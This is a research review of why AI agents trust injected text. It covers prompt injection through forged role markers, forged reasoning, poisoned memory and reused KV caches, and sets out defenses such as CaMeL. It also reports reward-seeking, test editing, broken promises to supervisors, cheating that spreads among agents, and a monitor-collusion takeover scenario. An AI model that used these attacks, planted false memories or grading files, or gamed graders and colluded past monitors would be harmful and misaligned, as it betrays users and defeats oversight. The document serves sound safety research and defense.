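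One test uses misleading content. The researchers paste the contents of several consecutive messages from a real agent conversation into a single message, with no markers between them, so a snippet from the middle sounds like one role but belongs to another. The other test uses fake structure. Every message contains random web text, so its wording gives no clue to the speaker, and the researchers surround part of one message with imitation markers made of ordinary tokens. For each model, they report the style of imitation that worked best.

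Models differed in which test fooled them. Misleading content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but fake structure did. GPT-5.4 made more errors on misleading content. In a related version of the test, Qwen3.5-27B answered every question about ordinary conversations correctly and every question about misleading content or its own imitated markers incorrectly. The results depend on how the question is worded, so the exact proportions mean little. Still, the answers seem to track behavior. Two open models each misattributed part of a tool return if and only if it came from an injection that had fooled that model.

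This explains why attackers do best when they forge both cues at once, which made several current models mistake injected text for the user's in over 95% of trials. It also corrects the claim that style matters most, since Gemini 3.6 Flash failed on text with no role-specific style. Edelman and colleagues describe the earlier theory as saying that models judge roles from style alone. Ye and colleagues' findings were broader, since their attacks also used stated sources. Both groups agree that models rely on cues an attacker can forge, but they disagree about which cues matter most.

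Position is another such cue. In gpt-oss-20b, Ye and colleagues found that untagged text at the start of the input registered almost entirely as system text, while a correctly tagged system message placed 100 tokens in scored only 5%. If position worked this way in every model, models should generally follow the earlier of two conflicting instructions. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested this on 14 open models with 1,080 scenarios. Each scenario contained incompatible instructions, such as different capitalization styles for the same field. The study kept the wording fixed and varied where each instruction appeared and how it was delivered.

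Models followed the first of two conflicting lines 72% to 95% of the time when both were in a single message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. When user messages, tool returns and saved notes conflicted, Qwen 3 models followed the later one 69% to 89% of the time, whereas gpt-oss models mostly followed the developer's message when they acted on any instruction. In tasks about choosing a tool or a place to write a file, every model tested, in every mode, followed a policy that came first in the real system or developer message less often than the same labeled text in a user message. Laddha and colleagues measured obedience, so a model may have recognized the system message and still not followed it. But their results make it unlikely that one ranking of cues holds for all models.

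### Why training can settle on a fragile rule

The correct rule for tracking roles is to find the most recent real start marker and read the role name after it. Edelman and colleagues show that a two-layer transformer can do this. They argue that models learn something else because several wrong rules work just as well on ordinary training data.

One wrong rule judges by content. Let D_u(x) be how often the token x appears in user messages and D_t(x) how often it appears in tool messages. Each token then gets a score:

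ℓ(x) = log(D_u(x)/D_t(x))

A positive score favors the user and a negative one favors the tool. The average is positive over user messages and negative over tool messages, and the chance of error shrinks quickly with more tokens. As an invented example, if the token scores in a user message are independent and average 0.2, then 50 tokens give a total of about 10, or odds of about 22,000 to 1. A model that used this rule would almost never misidentify the speaker in honest conversations of that kind.

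Another wrong rule responds to imitations of the start marker as well as to real ones. In the two-layer construction, a number η between 0 and 1 sets how much an imitation counts. At 0 the network ignores imitations, and at 1 it treats them like real markers. If the training data contain no imitations, η multiplies zero throughout the data, so every value of η gives the same outputs and loss. Training therefore does not favor the safe value, 0.

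For the three rules, Edelman and colleagues derive these results, with the content rule holding with high probability when messages contain enough evidence:

| Rule | Ordinary messages | Misleading content | Imitation markers | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by content | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Accept any start marker | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Accept only real start markers | Right | Right | Right | Right |

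According to the dependable-inputs view, the cause is a similar gap in the training data, where nothing penalizes the unsafe habit, so the model fails only when an attacker supplies the kind of input the data lacked.

The proof shows that the fragile rules fit the data, but not that training will produce them. To test whether it does, Edelman and colleagues trained small two-layer networks on artificial conversations. In the first phase, which imitated pretraining, 90% of the conversations had no markers, so content was usually the only guide to who was speaking. The second phase added real markers to every message. After both phases, the networks were almost perfect on ordinary conversations, but misleading content fooled them, and their attention went mostly to nearby content rather than the markers. Further training against misleading content made the networks rely more on structure, which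 left them vulnerable to imitation markers instead.

The order of training may therefore matter. A language model is trained on a huge amount of text without chat markers before it sees its first role tag, and predicting that text well often requires inferring who is speaking from the words alone. The model therefore already has a working method for identifying the speaker when it first sees the tags. This explanation fits the probe results, although the artificial conversations are far simpler than real ones.

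### Whether a model knows its own words

Forged reasoning raises the narrower question of whether a model can recognize text it did not write. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, altered the reasoning of four open models and placed it back under the reasoning tag. Even when warned that someone might have edited it, the models detected changes only slightly more often than chance. On two of three question sets, most results were not significantly better than chance even when the researchers deleted the second half of the reasoning. The models were no better at spotting edits to their own reasoning than to another model's. They could often locate an inserted step that had nothing to do with the problem, which suggests they noticed that the step was out of place rather than that someone else had written it.

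Other models do somewhat better. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text into a model's own turn that argued against one of its stable preferences, such as a preference for independent games over blockbusters. When asked afterward, Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing the inserted text in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was placed, and never denied writing text that was its own. When the inserted text was reasoning, the model returned to its original preference 48.6% of the time, often without identifying the text as inserted.

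A mismatch in style mainly changed whether the model disowned the text, while a mismatch in preference mainly changed whether the model followed it. The effect of style on attribution supports Ye and colleagues. But the models often went back to their old preference, which they would do less often if they obeyed whatever sounded like their own reasoning. The absurd forgeries may have succeeded partly because the models had no firm opinion about whether a shirt color could be a condition in a safety policy, though this has not been tested.

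Models also have cues to authorship that an outsider would find hard to copy. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, gave five models the same prompts and had each read every model's answers. Each model made more confident predictions when reading its own answers than when reading another's. The effect was absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and clearest at around 70 billion. The base version of OLMo-3 32B showed no such effect. After supervised training on example responses, the effect appeared only when the text was under the assistant tag, so recognition at that stage depended on both the words and the tag. Training on preferences between responses then extended the effect to text under other tags or none.

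When the researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B whether someone else had written the start of its answer, it used another cue, comparing the topic of the text with the topic it had intended to write about. Given an open prompt, such as a request to think of a food, the model commits to a topic and stores that intention before it writes anything. An attacker can copy a model's style from samples of its output, but usually cannot see what it was about to say. Nobody has shown that agents use this comparison to reject forged reasoning, and Asvin G. and Lindsey did not test conversations that mix a model's own text with tool returns.

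### True labels on false content

Even perfect role tracking would not prevent much of over-trust. If a search returns the wrong name for the chancellor of Germany, the model can correctly identify the text as a tool return, use it as intended, and still give the wrong answer, even though no impersonation has occurred. Similarly, Edelman and colleagues say that probes for role spoofing cannot detect an injection that doesn't involve it.

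In calibrated reliance, identifying a source only establishes whose accuracy rate, r, applies. The model must still estimate r and how far it falls when somebody has a reason to lie. Laddha and colleagues cite an experiment by Kumar and Chopra in which a note attributed to a "verified source" supported a wrong answer to a trivia question. In seven of eight models, the note overturned 45% to 88% of correct answers. It worked by making a claim appear more reliable, and it contained no command that a model could refuse.

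Role confusion therefore mainly explains why models obey instructions they shouldn't. It can also cause false beliefs, as when a model concludes from forged reasoning that a policy permits something it doesn't. But it does not explain why agents believe false search results that arrive through the search tool under the correct tag.

### Forged memory

Memory makes a correct label less useful still. Many assistants keep notes about their users and bring them back in later conversations. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes the process in two steps. After session t, the memory system updates its store, M, from the record of the session, τ:

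M_t = U(M_{t-1}, τ_t)

Before each session, it retrieves notes relevant to the user's new request, x:

c_t = ρ(M_{t-1}, x_t)

The record includes tool returns, so an attacker who tampers with one can get a false claim into M, and the memory system may retrieve that claim in any later session. The attacker does not have to alter the system message, the user's requests, the memory software or any later tool return.

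In the scenarios that Laddha and colleagues wrote, a saved note comes back in a user message, under a line calling it the assistant's own note from an earlier session. That label may be accurate and still not show that the note's content came from a stranger's web page. A model that tracked roles perfectly in the later session would still trust the note as a memory, because the assistant did save it. The mistake happened earlier, when the system saved an outsider's claim without recording its source.

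Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured each step of such an attack. They planted text in documents to make assistants store false facts about their users, such as a preference for a certain brand. For the attack to work, the system had to store the false memory, retrieve it in a new conversation, and act on it. The system stored the false memory up to 99.8% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi-K2.6. Once the memory was retrieved, agents did what the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model. When a separate program managed the memories, the full attack changed the assistant's behavior in 41% to 74% of conversational tests.

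Models differed greatly in how often they stored false memories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 in the study's 200 cases that aimed to change agents' actions. This suggests that a model can refuse to turn a document's claims into memories. But in systems where a separate program writes the memories, the assistant may not control what is stored.

A false memory can mislead an assistant about what its user wants, even when the assistant correctly identifies who is speaking. For example, if its memory contains a false note that the user always wants exported files sent to a certain address, the assistant may send them there to follow the user's wishes. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four channels through which false claims enter memory and nine weaknesses that attackers can exploit, spread across the model, its system prompt and the surrounding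 software. It finds that agents designed to write and retrieve memories more aggressively are easier to exploit, and that existing defenses against prompt injection do not cover these attacks.

### Shared caches

Some internal signals never appear as text. For each token it processes, a transformer stores intermediate results, called keys and values, in a KV cache, and attention uses them when the model processes later tokens. Providers reuse this cache to avoid processing the same text twice, and some experimental systems also share cached reasoning between queries.

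The keys and values a model caches for a passage depend on everything before it. Suppose a model writes misleading reasoning, R₁, followed by a harmless-looking passage, R₂. If the system deletes R₁ but keeps the cache for R₂, that cache still differs from the one R₂ would produce alone. Zhu, Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*, used this to influence later answers on three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack succeeded up to 79% of the time when the later query was the same, and 16% to 46% when it was a different query on a related subject. A detector that read the retained text flagged only 1% of it. That text did contain the attacker's answer, so the deleted reasoning does not explain the whole effect.

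An attacker with direct access to a model's cache can steer its output without changing the visible prompt. Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025), in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, did this to Qwen 3 models by replacing part of the cache with values computed from a conversation on a different topic. Few outsiders could get such access, but a model would have no wording or tag by which to recognize the change.

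The comparison with a stored intention is vulnerable in the same way, because the intention is also in the cache. When Asvin G. and Lindsey replaced the cached entries for the user's request, Llama-3.1-70B disowned openings it had written, on all eight topics they tried. The reverse replacement made the model accept openings the researchers had written for it, on all five topics they tested.

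## The view that models follow whatever seems to be graded

A model can correctly identify a text's source and still follow the text instead of its user if the text appears to reveal how a grader will score the answer. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, asked a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 (a copy saved late in a training run) for a random odd number. The request came with a stray block of metadata describing a grader that rewarded even outputs. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

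The metadata was a reward hint, text that appears to reveal what the grader will reward, and the model acted on it even though it contained no instruction. On this view, such hints carry special authority because the grader determines which behavior training strengthens, whatever the task, so working out what it rewards is useful almost everywhere. A model that learned to do this as a general habit would look for signs of what the grader rewards and follow them even when they conflict with what its user wants.

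### Measuring the grader's influence

The researchers picked that transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the behavior is. Ordinary behavior also reveals little, because a good grader rewards what the developer wants, so a model that aims only for a high score gives the same answers as one that tries to do the task well. A model can also act on a belief about its grader without writing the belief down. In the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader and checked whether their behavior changed.

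The researchers began with harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to build a list in Python with a loop or with a one-line form called a comprehension. A language model wrote about 4,600 documents, including blog posts, memos and academic papers, set in a world where OpenAI's automated code grader rewards comprehensions. Another 4,600 documents described a different authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, that prefers loops. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) one copy of the model on both sets and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks that didn't mention anyone's preferences, and counted the comprehensions.

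If f is a feature such as using comprehensions, G the grader and D the opposing authority, then

grader gap = rate of f when G prefers f and D prefers not-f − rate of f when G prefers not-f and D prefers f

A positive gap means the model follows the grader. The paper converts each rate to log-odds so that it can average over features with different starting rates.

The opposing authority solves a problem from the researchers' early experiments. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership and then given it documents in which European law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law, and wrote comprehensions. A helpful model might likewise adopt a grader's preferences because it assumes that users share them. That explanation doesn't apply when the model has learned that users want the opposite. The researchers also kept descriptions of how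 AI models behave out of the documents, because a model might simply have copied the behavior described.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this partly to weak training and partly to the original model, which already favored the grader.

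### What changed during o3's training

The researchers then applied the method to four checkpoints from an o3 training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 versions of each checkpoint to cover three style choices and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favor grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever authority the grader was paired with. The gaps between the other authorities changed less. If the later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents, those gaps should have grown too.

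The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. It was measured in a single run of one model family, on mostly short, simple tasks. The later checkpoints' reasoning referred to the documents more often, and almost always to the grader's preferences rather than anyone else's. This could mean the documents about graders were easier to recall. But the documents were the same at every checkpoint, so a flaw in them would not by itself explain a change during training.

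Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. A model needed a file-editing tool to finish its task, but could get permission to continue only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The figures show how often each copy broke its promise.

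| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it was given any documents, so the documents in which the grader rewards completion did not make it dishonest. Documents in which the grader rewards honesty made it mostly honest, but those in which the leadership demands honesty made little difference. In a second test, where the model faced pressure to falsify regulatory reports, the gap was also small early in training and large late in training.

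Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's activations showed awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell. Awareness alone would not show that a model serves its grader, but the Fable result suggests that the representation affects what the model does.

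### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high score through a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task as intended. The term describes what a model does, while reward-seeking describes what the model's behavior depends on. A model can hack out of narrow habit, for example by marking difficult tests to be skipped, without representing a grader. A reward-seeking model may never hack if its grader has no exploitable flaws.

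Training a model to exploit its tests can still increase its grader gap. Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, trained gpt-oss-120b and the open model Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks that they could pass by editing the tests, and both learned to do it. Højmark and colleagues measured the grader gap before and after this training, using the choice between comprehensions and loops. Averaged over the three opposing authorities, the gap rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents Højmark and colleagues used never mentioned the exploit, so the training seems to have taught gpt-oss-120b something broader than how to edit a test file. Redwood had also observed that gpt-oss-120b developed a stronger tendency to hack than Kimi K2.5 did.

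Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found less spillover in the smaller gpt-oss-20b. After they trained it in coding environments with exploitable tests, its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on one part of ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the task, so that a model can pass only by cheating. They also tried writing tasks with a crude, stated grading rule, such as a thank-you note scored by counting phrases like "grateful". The model exploited these rules only slightly more often after training, though it already did so often and had less room to change.

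Khursheed and colleagues had trained other copies of gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution that forbade gaming evaluations. Even after the same training on exploitable code, these copies exploited announced grading rules less often than the original, but they still learned to cheat on the coding tests. A model's tendency to exploit announced grading rules can therefore change separately from its tendency to cheat on tests, at least in a model of this size.

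### Hints about the right answer

An older line of research places hints in multiple-choice questions and checks whether the model says it used them. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) used six kinds of hint: a user's suggestion, an earlier answer, a visual pattern, a metadata field, grading code and improperly obtained information. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which reused the design, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make models exploit hints more, the models learned to do so but mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

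Young extended the test to 12 models with public parameters. Each answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, about 29% of the hinted runs. In those cases, the rate of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models least often acknowledged hints based on consistency with an earlier answer (35.5%) and users' suggestions (53.9%), although Young had expected the lowest rates for metadata and grading code. Three ways of classifying the same answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

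These experiments show that written reasoning doesn't reliably reveal what influenced a model. They are weaker evidence of how much a model relies on a hint, because how often it mentions the hint and how much it relies on it can change independently. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates the two using arithmetic problems whose hints are right 75% of the time during training, so a model can score about 75% by copying them. Four changes to the training method all made models mention the hint more often. Only one also made the model much more accurate than ordinary reinforcement learning did when the hint was wrong.

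In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B-A3B to follow hints. They put a wrong hint in half of the training questions and rewarded the model for giving the hinted answer on those questions and the correct answer on the rest. For comparison, they kept the model fixed and had a second model repeatedly rewrite its system prompt to earn the same reward. The rewritten prompts often described the strategy in detail, while the reasoning of the models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently. Following a hint takes so little work that a model doesn't need to reason about it in writing, so a reader of its reasoning may see nothing wrong when an attacker supplies the hint.

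However, a hint that names an answer is a poor test of reward-seeking. If a metadata field lists A as the answer, that is evidence that A is correct. A model should give that evidence some weight, depending on the source's accuracy, even if its only goal is to answer correctly. The request for an odd number avoids this ambiguity because 4 is even regardless of how the grader works.

### Accepted cheating among agents

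Agents that work in teams can also learn from one another's results which submissions are accepted. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a problem from ImpossibleBench and was told not to tamper with the tests or write code for specific test inputs, and to stop and explain why if the task was impossible. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code that usually showed whether each submission had been accepted or rejected.

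Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested and in two small open models. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Vaid considers two explanations. One is that the agent takes an accepted cheat as a sign of what the system permits. The other is that the agent imitates the cheat it sees in the record, because every correct solution has failed the faulty test and it has no working method of its own.

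The best evidence against pure imitation is that agents cheated even when they had nothing to imitate. Vaid gave single agents an empty record and one extra sentence stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Thirty of these 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and no such sentence. The single agents had no teammates, but lone agents without the sentence had rarely cheated either. Labels also affected how often agents cheated. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. With the same warning from an honest teammate, 82% of agents cheated if the cheat carried an "accepted" label, compared with 20% if it had no label.

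Imitation explains other results better. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labeled it rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents that used no labels, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

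The two explanations can both be true. Agents could run the visible tests themselves, so they could still learn how to pass from a cheat that was rejected or unlabeled. But an agent would want to use that method only if it had some inclination to pass the faulty test. Agents may therefore learn how to cheat by imitation and get their reason for cheating from information about what is accepted.

That reason need not be reward, though. Vaid added a note to the accepted record admitting that the test was faulty, but didn't change the condition for acceptance. An agent that cared only about acceptance should have ignored the note, but copying fell from 86% to 44% in GPT-4.1 and from 95% to 81% in gpt-5.6-luna. GPT-4.1 in particular seems to have treated acceptance partly as evidence that the cheat was legitimate. In their written reasoning, the agents often cited acceptance as a sign that the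 team allowed the approach.

### What an attacker gains by announcing a reward

An attacker can use a false reward hint to get around the rule that models should not obey instructions in tool returns. The hint is a claim about the grader rather than a command. If the model accepts the claim and pursues the reward, it will choose the attacker's action without being told to.

Højmark and colleagues ran an experiment similar to this attack. They wrote in the prompt that the grader rewarded one coding style and that another authority preferred the opposite, then swapped the two preferences. The table shows the grader gaps, in percentage points, when this text was in the user's message.

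| Model | Grader against users | Grader against OpenAI's leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Early o3 checkpoint | +56 | +50 |
| Late o3 checkpoint | +69 | +48 |
| GPT-5.5 | +17 | +5 |

The o3 checkpoints readily followed a stated reward, while GPT-5.5, which had gone through safety training, mostly did not. GPT-5.5 responded more when the same text was in the developer's message, perhaps because OpenAI trains its models to give developers more authority. An attacker would probably have less success than the researchers did, because the researchers told the models to reason explicitly about each authority's preferences, and without that instruction the models often ignored the text. The choice of coding style was also harmless, so the model gave up nothing by following the false reward.

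Models are also often suspicious of such claims. With a one-line tag in the user's message that looked like the name of a hidden test, GPT-5.5's gaps fell from +40 to -5 against users and from +19 to -9 against the leadership. In one transcript it wondered whether the grader's stated preference was a "trap". Reasoning about tests and oversight became more common during o3's training, which the researchers think is why stated rewards failed to show the increase in reward-seeking that fine-tuning revealed. They prefer the fine-tuning result, partly because it agrees with what they expected reinforcement learning to do. For security, the prompt result matters more, since most attackers can write only to the prompt. (An attacker could publish false documents about graders and hope that a developer trains on them. But in these experiments the documents made up all of the fine-tuning data, and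 in an ordinary training set they would be a tiny fraction.)

A model that doubts a stated reward may still be following its grader. One model in these experiments rejected the stated reward and chose the users' style because it judged that graders would actually reward siding with users. An attacker needs a more believable claim to influence such a model, which may trust evidence it finds itself more than an announcement. In tasks designed to elicit reward-seeking, o3 checkpoints with command-line access searched for grading scripts and similar files in roughly a quarter to a third of runs. After finding a hidden script that checked for a particular code pattern, one model added that pattern to its program, though the pattern had nothing to do with the task.

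Anyone who can write to a project's files could plant a false grading script there. Vaid's experiments suggest that planted records can work too, since many of them involved placing another agent's cheat in the record and labeling it accepted. Agents copied the cheat in 48 of 84 cases when a real agent had written it, but in only 11 of 84 when the experimenters had. Neither study tested whether such a file could make a deployed model act against its user.

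What kind of reward an attacker should promise depends on what the model wants. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward is only one of several goals that training could favor. It uses "fitness-seeker" for any model that pursues its own selection by the training process, or something closely tied to it, and describes three idealized kinds. One wants a high reward on the current episode, meaning all the actions that share a reward. Another cares only about the reward that follows its current action, which reinforcement learning represents as

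G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ discounts later steps. If the only reward comes at the end of an episode and there is no discounting, these two behave alike. The third kind wants influence over how the deployed AI behaves, and will give up reward to keep it. A false grading rule might move the first two. The third would respond to claims about what gets a model deployed or replaced.

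Redwood Research proposes "honest tests" to expose reward-seekers. Developers would offer a model real control over its own reward inside an isolated system, without deceiving it about the situation. In theory, a model that cares only about the current episode would take the maximum reward even if developers would then never deploy it. An influence-seeker would refuse the offer to avoid detection. But a model has good reason to doubt the offer, because developers could interrupt it as soon as it accepts and train the behavior away. Developers could try to build a reputation for honesty or train models to believe such offers. However, a model trained to believe promises of reward might also believe an attacker's.

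The attack is also harder in deployment, where there may be no grader. Redwood Research distinguishes two kinds of model. The first acts as if it were in training whatever the evidence, while the second pursues reward only in proportion to how likely training seems. A false reward could work on the first kind in any conversation, but to influence the second, the attacker would also have to make the conversation look like training.

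The attacker could also be another AI. Developers may assign one copy of a model to monitor another, and a reward-seeking monitor would normally report misbehavior because its own grader rewards reporting. Redwood Research considers a case in which the monitored copy promises to reward the monitor after seizing control if the monitor lets its attack through. An AI that had taken over would need few of its resources to keep such a promise, so the monitor might have some reason to believe it. Redwood Research is unsure how much this should worry developers, because a monitor may not care about a reward that arrives long after its decision.

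## The view that separation must be built in rather than learned

Although the explanations so far trace over-trust to something a model has learned, Willison doubts that better training can be enough against an adversary. Vendors sell filters that they say catch 95% of attacks, but Willison calls 95% a failing grade in web security. An attacker can keep trying until something works. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, 50 attempts would give an attacker a 92% chance of at least one success. At 1% per attempt, the chance would still be about 40%. On this view, developers should decide in advance what each input may influence, and enforce that decision with ordinary software that does not rely on the model's judgment.

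### Three conditions for data theft

An attacker can steal data through an agent that can access private data, read text a stranger could have written, and send information out. Willison warns that the third condition is easy to meet by accident. An agent can leak data by loading an image from an address that contains the stolen text, or by showing the user a link to click. One GitHub connector met all three conditions by itself because it could read issues filed by strangers, open private code and publish changes.

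If a developer removes any one of the three, the theft fails even if the attacker completely fools the model. But the rule covers only theft. An agent that can't send data out could still delete its user's emails if an attacker instructed it to in a message. The rule also excludes many useful products, since an assistant that answers email needs all three. Developers can instead keep all three and control how they connect. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper whose designs do this by giving up general-purpose agents.

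### Planning before reading

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and can call tools, but never sees text from outside sources. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. When the quarantined model summarizes an email, the privileged model receives only a name for the summary, such as "email-summary-1", which it can use to have the software display the summary without reading the text itself.

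This protects the control flow (which tools the agent calls and in what order) but not the data flow (the values that pass between those calls). If the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in a file, an attacker who can edit the file can make it return a different address, and the privileged model will send Bob's document there. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw in 2025 and built CaMeL to fix it.

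Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains CaMeL using the example of a user who asks it to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The privileged model sees the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract an address from it, and calls the email tool with a fixed subject, a fixed body and that address.
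2. A custom interpreter runs the program. It fetches the email and tags it as coming from an untrusted source.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter tags the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
4. Before sending, the interpreter checks a policy for the email tool. If the address is one the user already trusts, the message goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

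Suppose the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's passwords. The program has no step for that, and the model that wrote it never read the instruction. If the email instead causes the quarantined model to return the attacker's address, the policy check catches it, and neither protection requires a model to detect the attack.

Outside text can still influence which planned steps run. If a program pays an invoice when it is overdue and files it otherwise, whoever writes the invoice chooses between paying and filing. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. It does not count this as a breach, because the attacker can only pick among actions that the user's request already led to.

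### Security and cost

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested CaMeL on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office work while attackers plant instructions in what the agents' tools return. They ran each combination of 16 user tasks and nine attacks up to three times. They also tested their own agent, Randori, which tracks data in a similar way.

| System | Tasks done with GPT-5.2 | Tasks done with MiMo-v2.5 | Attacks resisted, both models |
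|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% | 70.8% | 617 of 622 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 37.5% | 588 of 588 |
| Randori | 75.0% | 64.6% | 862 of 864 |

The task figures come from runs without attacks and are uncertain by roughly 20 to 25 points either way, because there were only 16 tasks. The CaMeL security figures cover only the runs that finished. Even so, the policies seem to have cut CaMeL's usefulness nearly in half while stopping only a handful of additional attacks. Planning before reading provided most of the protection, because in 97 of the 144 combinations the attack needed a step that no sensible plan for the user's task would include.

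The benchmark probably understates how much the policies help. When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran AgentDojo's attacks on a version with several cooperating agents, GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL. They warn that this result is little evidence of how it would handle stronger attacks, since attackers who adapt have succeeded against every frontier model in larger tests. In one of Garby and colleagues' tasks, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With policies off, CaMeL's planner wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose which tools to run.

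The policies interfere with ordinary tasks, which often need to pass outside data to a sensitive tool. Paying a bill, for example, means taking the amount and the account number from a document somebody else wrote. Randori handles this with endorsement, in which the planner marks certain outside data as acceptable before the agent has read any of it. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement, Randori completed fewer tasks.

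Somebody must also write and maintain the policies, a burden the CaMeL paper acknowledges. The paper also notes that users who face too many approval requests may start approving everything. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds that each policy check covers only one step, so the policies cannot naturally express a rule about a whole run, such as requiring that some action eventually happen.

Other systems try to avoid unnecessary blocking by labeling data more precisely. In a simple tracker, trust can only fall, so an agent that has read one untrusted page may find its sensitive tools blocked for the rest of the task. *APPA* (2026) lets the agent inspect such a page in a separate, confined context, and can restore trust to text that has passed through an approved cleaning step. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a tool call and keeps only their labels. Under a policy that blocks sensitive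 calls with an untrusted label, it blocked all 34 attack calls on AgentDojo. But it ranked a real influence above a false one only about 85% of the time, so the labels again depend partly on a fallible judgment.

### Where tracking fails

A guarantee about data flow holds only where the software tracks every flow, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. One gap arises when a program skips a step. Suppose a program sets two variables, "rich" and "low", to true. If the user's balance is above some threshold, it sets "low" to false. Then, if "low" is still true, it sets "rich" to false. When the balance is high, the program skips the step that changes "rich", so CaMeL doesn't mark "rich" as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. The policy will then allow the program to send an email that depends on "rich".

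CaMeL has another gap outside its interpreter. When a program fails, CaMeL has the planner try again, and it does not track what passes through this retry loop. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so an attacker who can trigger many retries could extract the secret one bit at a time. Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into text could make the value count as trusted.

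Their remedy is a small programming language for agents, with a computer-checked proof. Roughly, the proof shows that in programs without endorsement, changing the secret inputs cannot change the probabilities of the public outputs, setting aside whether the program finishes. Likewise, changing the untrusted inputs cannot change the probabilities of the trusted outputs. The theorem covers programs that a model writes while the agent is running, so even a planner under an attacker's control could not write one that breaks the rule. The theorem assumes that the developer has labeled every source correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool.

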